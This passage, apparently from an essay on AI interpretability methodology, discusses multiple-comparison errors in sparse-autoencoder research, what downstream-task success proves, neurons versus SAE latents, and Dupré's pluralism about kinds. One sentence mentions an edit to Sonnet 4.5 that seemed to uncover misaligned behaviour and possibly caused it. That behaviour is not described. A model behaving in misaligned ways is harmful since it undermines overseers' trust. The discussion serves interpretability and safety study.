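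Selective reporting also inflates the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance, and it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Researchers who try many latents, layers and steering strengths risk the same error. If each of 20 useless settings independently has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations, and SAEs with random parts or from untrained networks are such alternatives.

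Success on a downstream task is stronger evidence when nobody selected for it. Nanda and colleagues discuss a direction that affects whether a model says it doesn't know something. Such a direction is easy to find by searching for one with this effect, so its existence shows little. But in an earlier study, researchers found one among SAE latents while looking for latents that distinguish entities the model knows about from entities it doesn't. They hadn't selected for an effect on refusals to answer, so the latent's influence on refusals is better evidence that the model uses it.

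Successful edits have other explanations too. The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the edit could have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to uncover. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they consider it important to rule out.

A dictionary's record of success on downstream tasks would be most persuasive if researchers chose the tasks after finishing the dictionary, the tasks had little in common, and each allowed only a few latents and a fixed procedure. Dictionaries with random parts would also have to fail at those tasks. It would help if researchers could use the latents to predict which edits would have side effects, because an incorrect dictionary is less likely to predict failures as well as successes. No SAE has such a record yet.

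A different decomposition that does equally well would weaken the inference from task performance to correctness more than anything else, since the two cannot both be the only correct one. SAEs already provide alternatives to one another, because runs with different seeds and sizes give partly different latents. The network's own neurons have recently become another alternative.

### Several correct decompositions

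Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the most confident recent defence of full reverse engineering in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). The essay rejects the idea that a lack of room leads networks to mix unrelated concepts within neurons. On this account, a network's building blocks are its own neurons and their connections, which "means we can study networks directly, instead of first untangling them". The problem SAEs are meant to solve would then mostly not exist.

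Cammarata attributes earlier evidence for mixing in neurons largely to weak tools and older models. In 2023 the typical neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and researchers at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, roughly 90 percent of neurons had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained, with the two poles of each neuron treated separately. An apparently mixed neuron had often started with one case and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

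A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". According to testingthewaters, the study found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

Cammarata acknowledges that how many neurons have "one job" depends on what counts as one job. Someone who counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job will find more single-job neurons than someone who counts them as two. Cammarata doubts that this matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron. But it can matter a great deal to a user who wants to remove "do it yourself" without affecting "iy". That user needs a finer unit than a neuron that handles both, even if that neuron is one of the network's own units.

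This suggests a middle position, on which several decompositions can each be right at their own level of detail. It draws on the pluralism about kinds that John Dupré developed in work on biological classification and in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). Dupré argues that there are many legitimate ways to sort things into kinds, that these ways can cut across one another, and that none is privileged for every purpose. Botanists group onions and garlic with some ornamental flowers because of their ancestry, while cooks separate onions from garlic and ignore the flowers. Both groupings follow real similarities between the plants. Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism. It is realist because the similarities exist regardless of people's interests, which affect only the choice of which similarities to use.

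On this view, a user's purpose can determine whether a dictionary should have one latent for punctuation or separate latents for commas and full stops, but it cannot make either distinction real. The finer latents are correct only if the network treats commas alike and differently from full stops. The lookup table that gives each activation vector its own latent fails this requirement because it captures no similarity between texts. A latent for words starting with S also fails if it leaves out "short" because of feature absorption, since the exception reflects no difference in the model's ability to spell the word.

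Differences in grain alone are a mild form of pluralism. If each latent in a small dictionary corresponded to a group of latents in a larger one, a realist could say that the correct decomposition is a tree and that each dictionary shows one level of it. Cammarata found something like this across networks of different sizes, where a small image model had one neuron for cars and a larger one had several for specific kinds of car. But those are different networks, so this doesn't show that one network has several correct decompositions. Lindsey mentions new research that describes a model's cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is also compatible with either a single tree or several correct decompositions.

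Dupré's view goes further, because it allows kinds that cut across each other and don't fit into a single hierarchy. SAEs may provide an example. Gerasimov and colleagues found latents that changed from seed to seed but occupied much the same region of activation space. A pluralist can treat each set of latents as one of many acceptable ways to divide the region. A realist can answer that the region itself is the network's unit and that the divisions are arbitrary. To decide between them, researchers could test whether later layers respond to the individual directions or only to the region as a whole.

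Pluralism also limits what success can prove. If an SAE and a set of neurons both do well on many unrelated tasks, a pluralist concludes that each has captured real similarities in how the network treats its inputs, and doesn't ask which is the true decomposition. But the pluralist can't accept both if they lead to conflicting predictions about the same edit. If one implies that removing a direction will leave the model's ability to use French intact and the other implies that it won't, running the edit will show that at least one of them is wrong.
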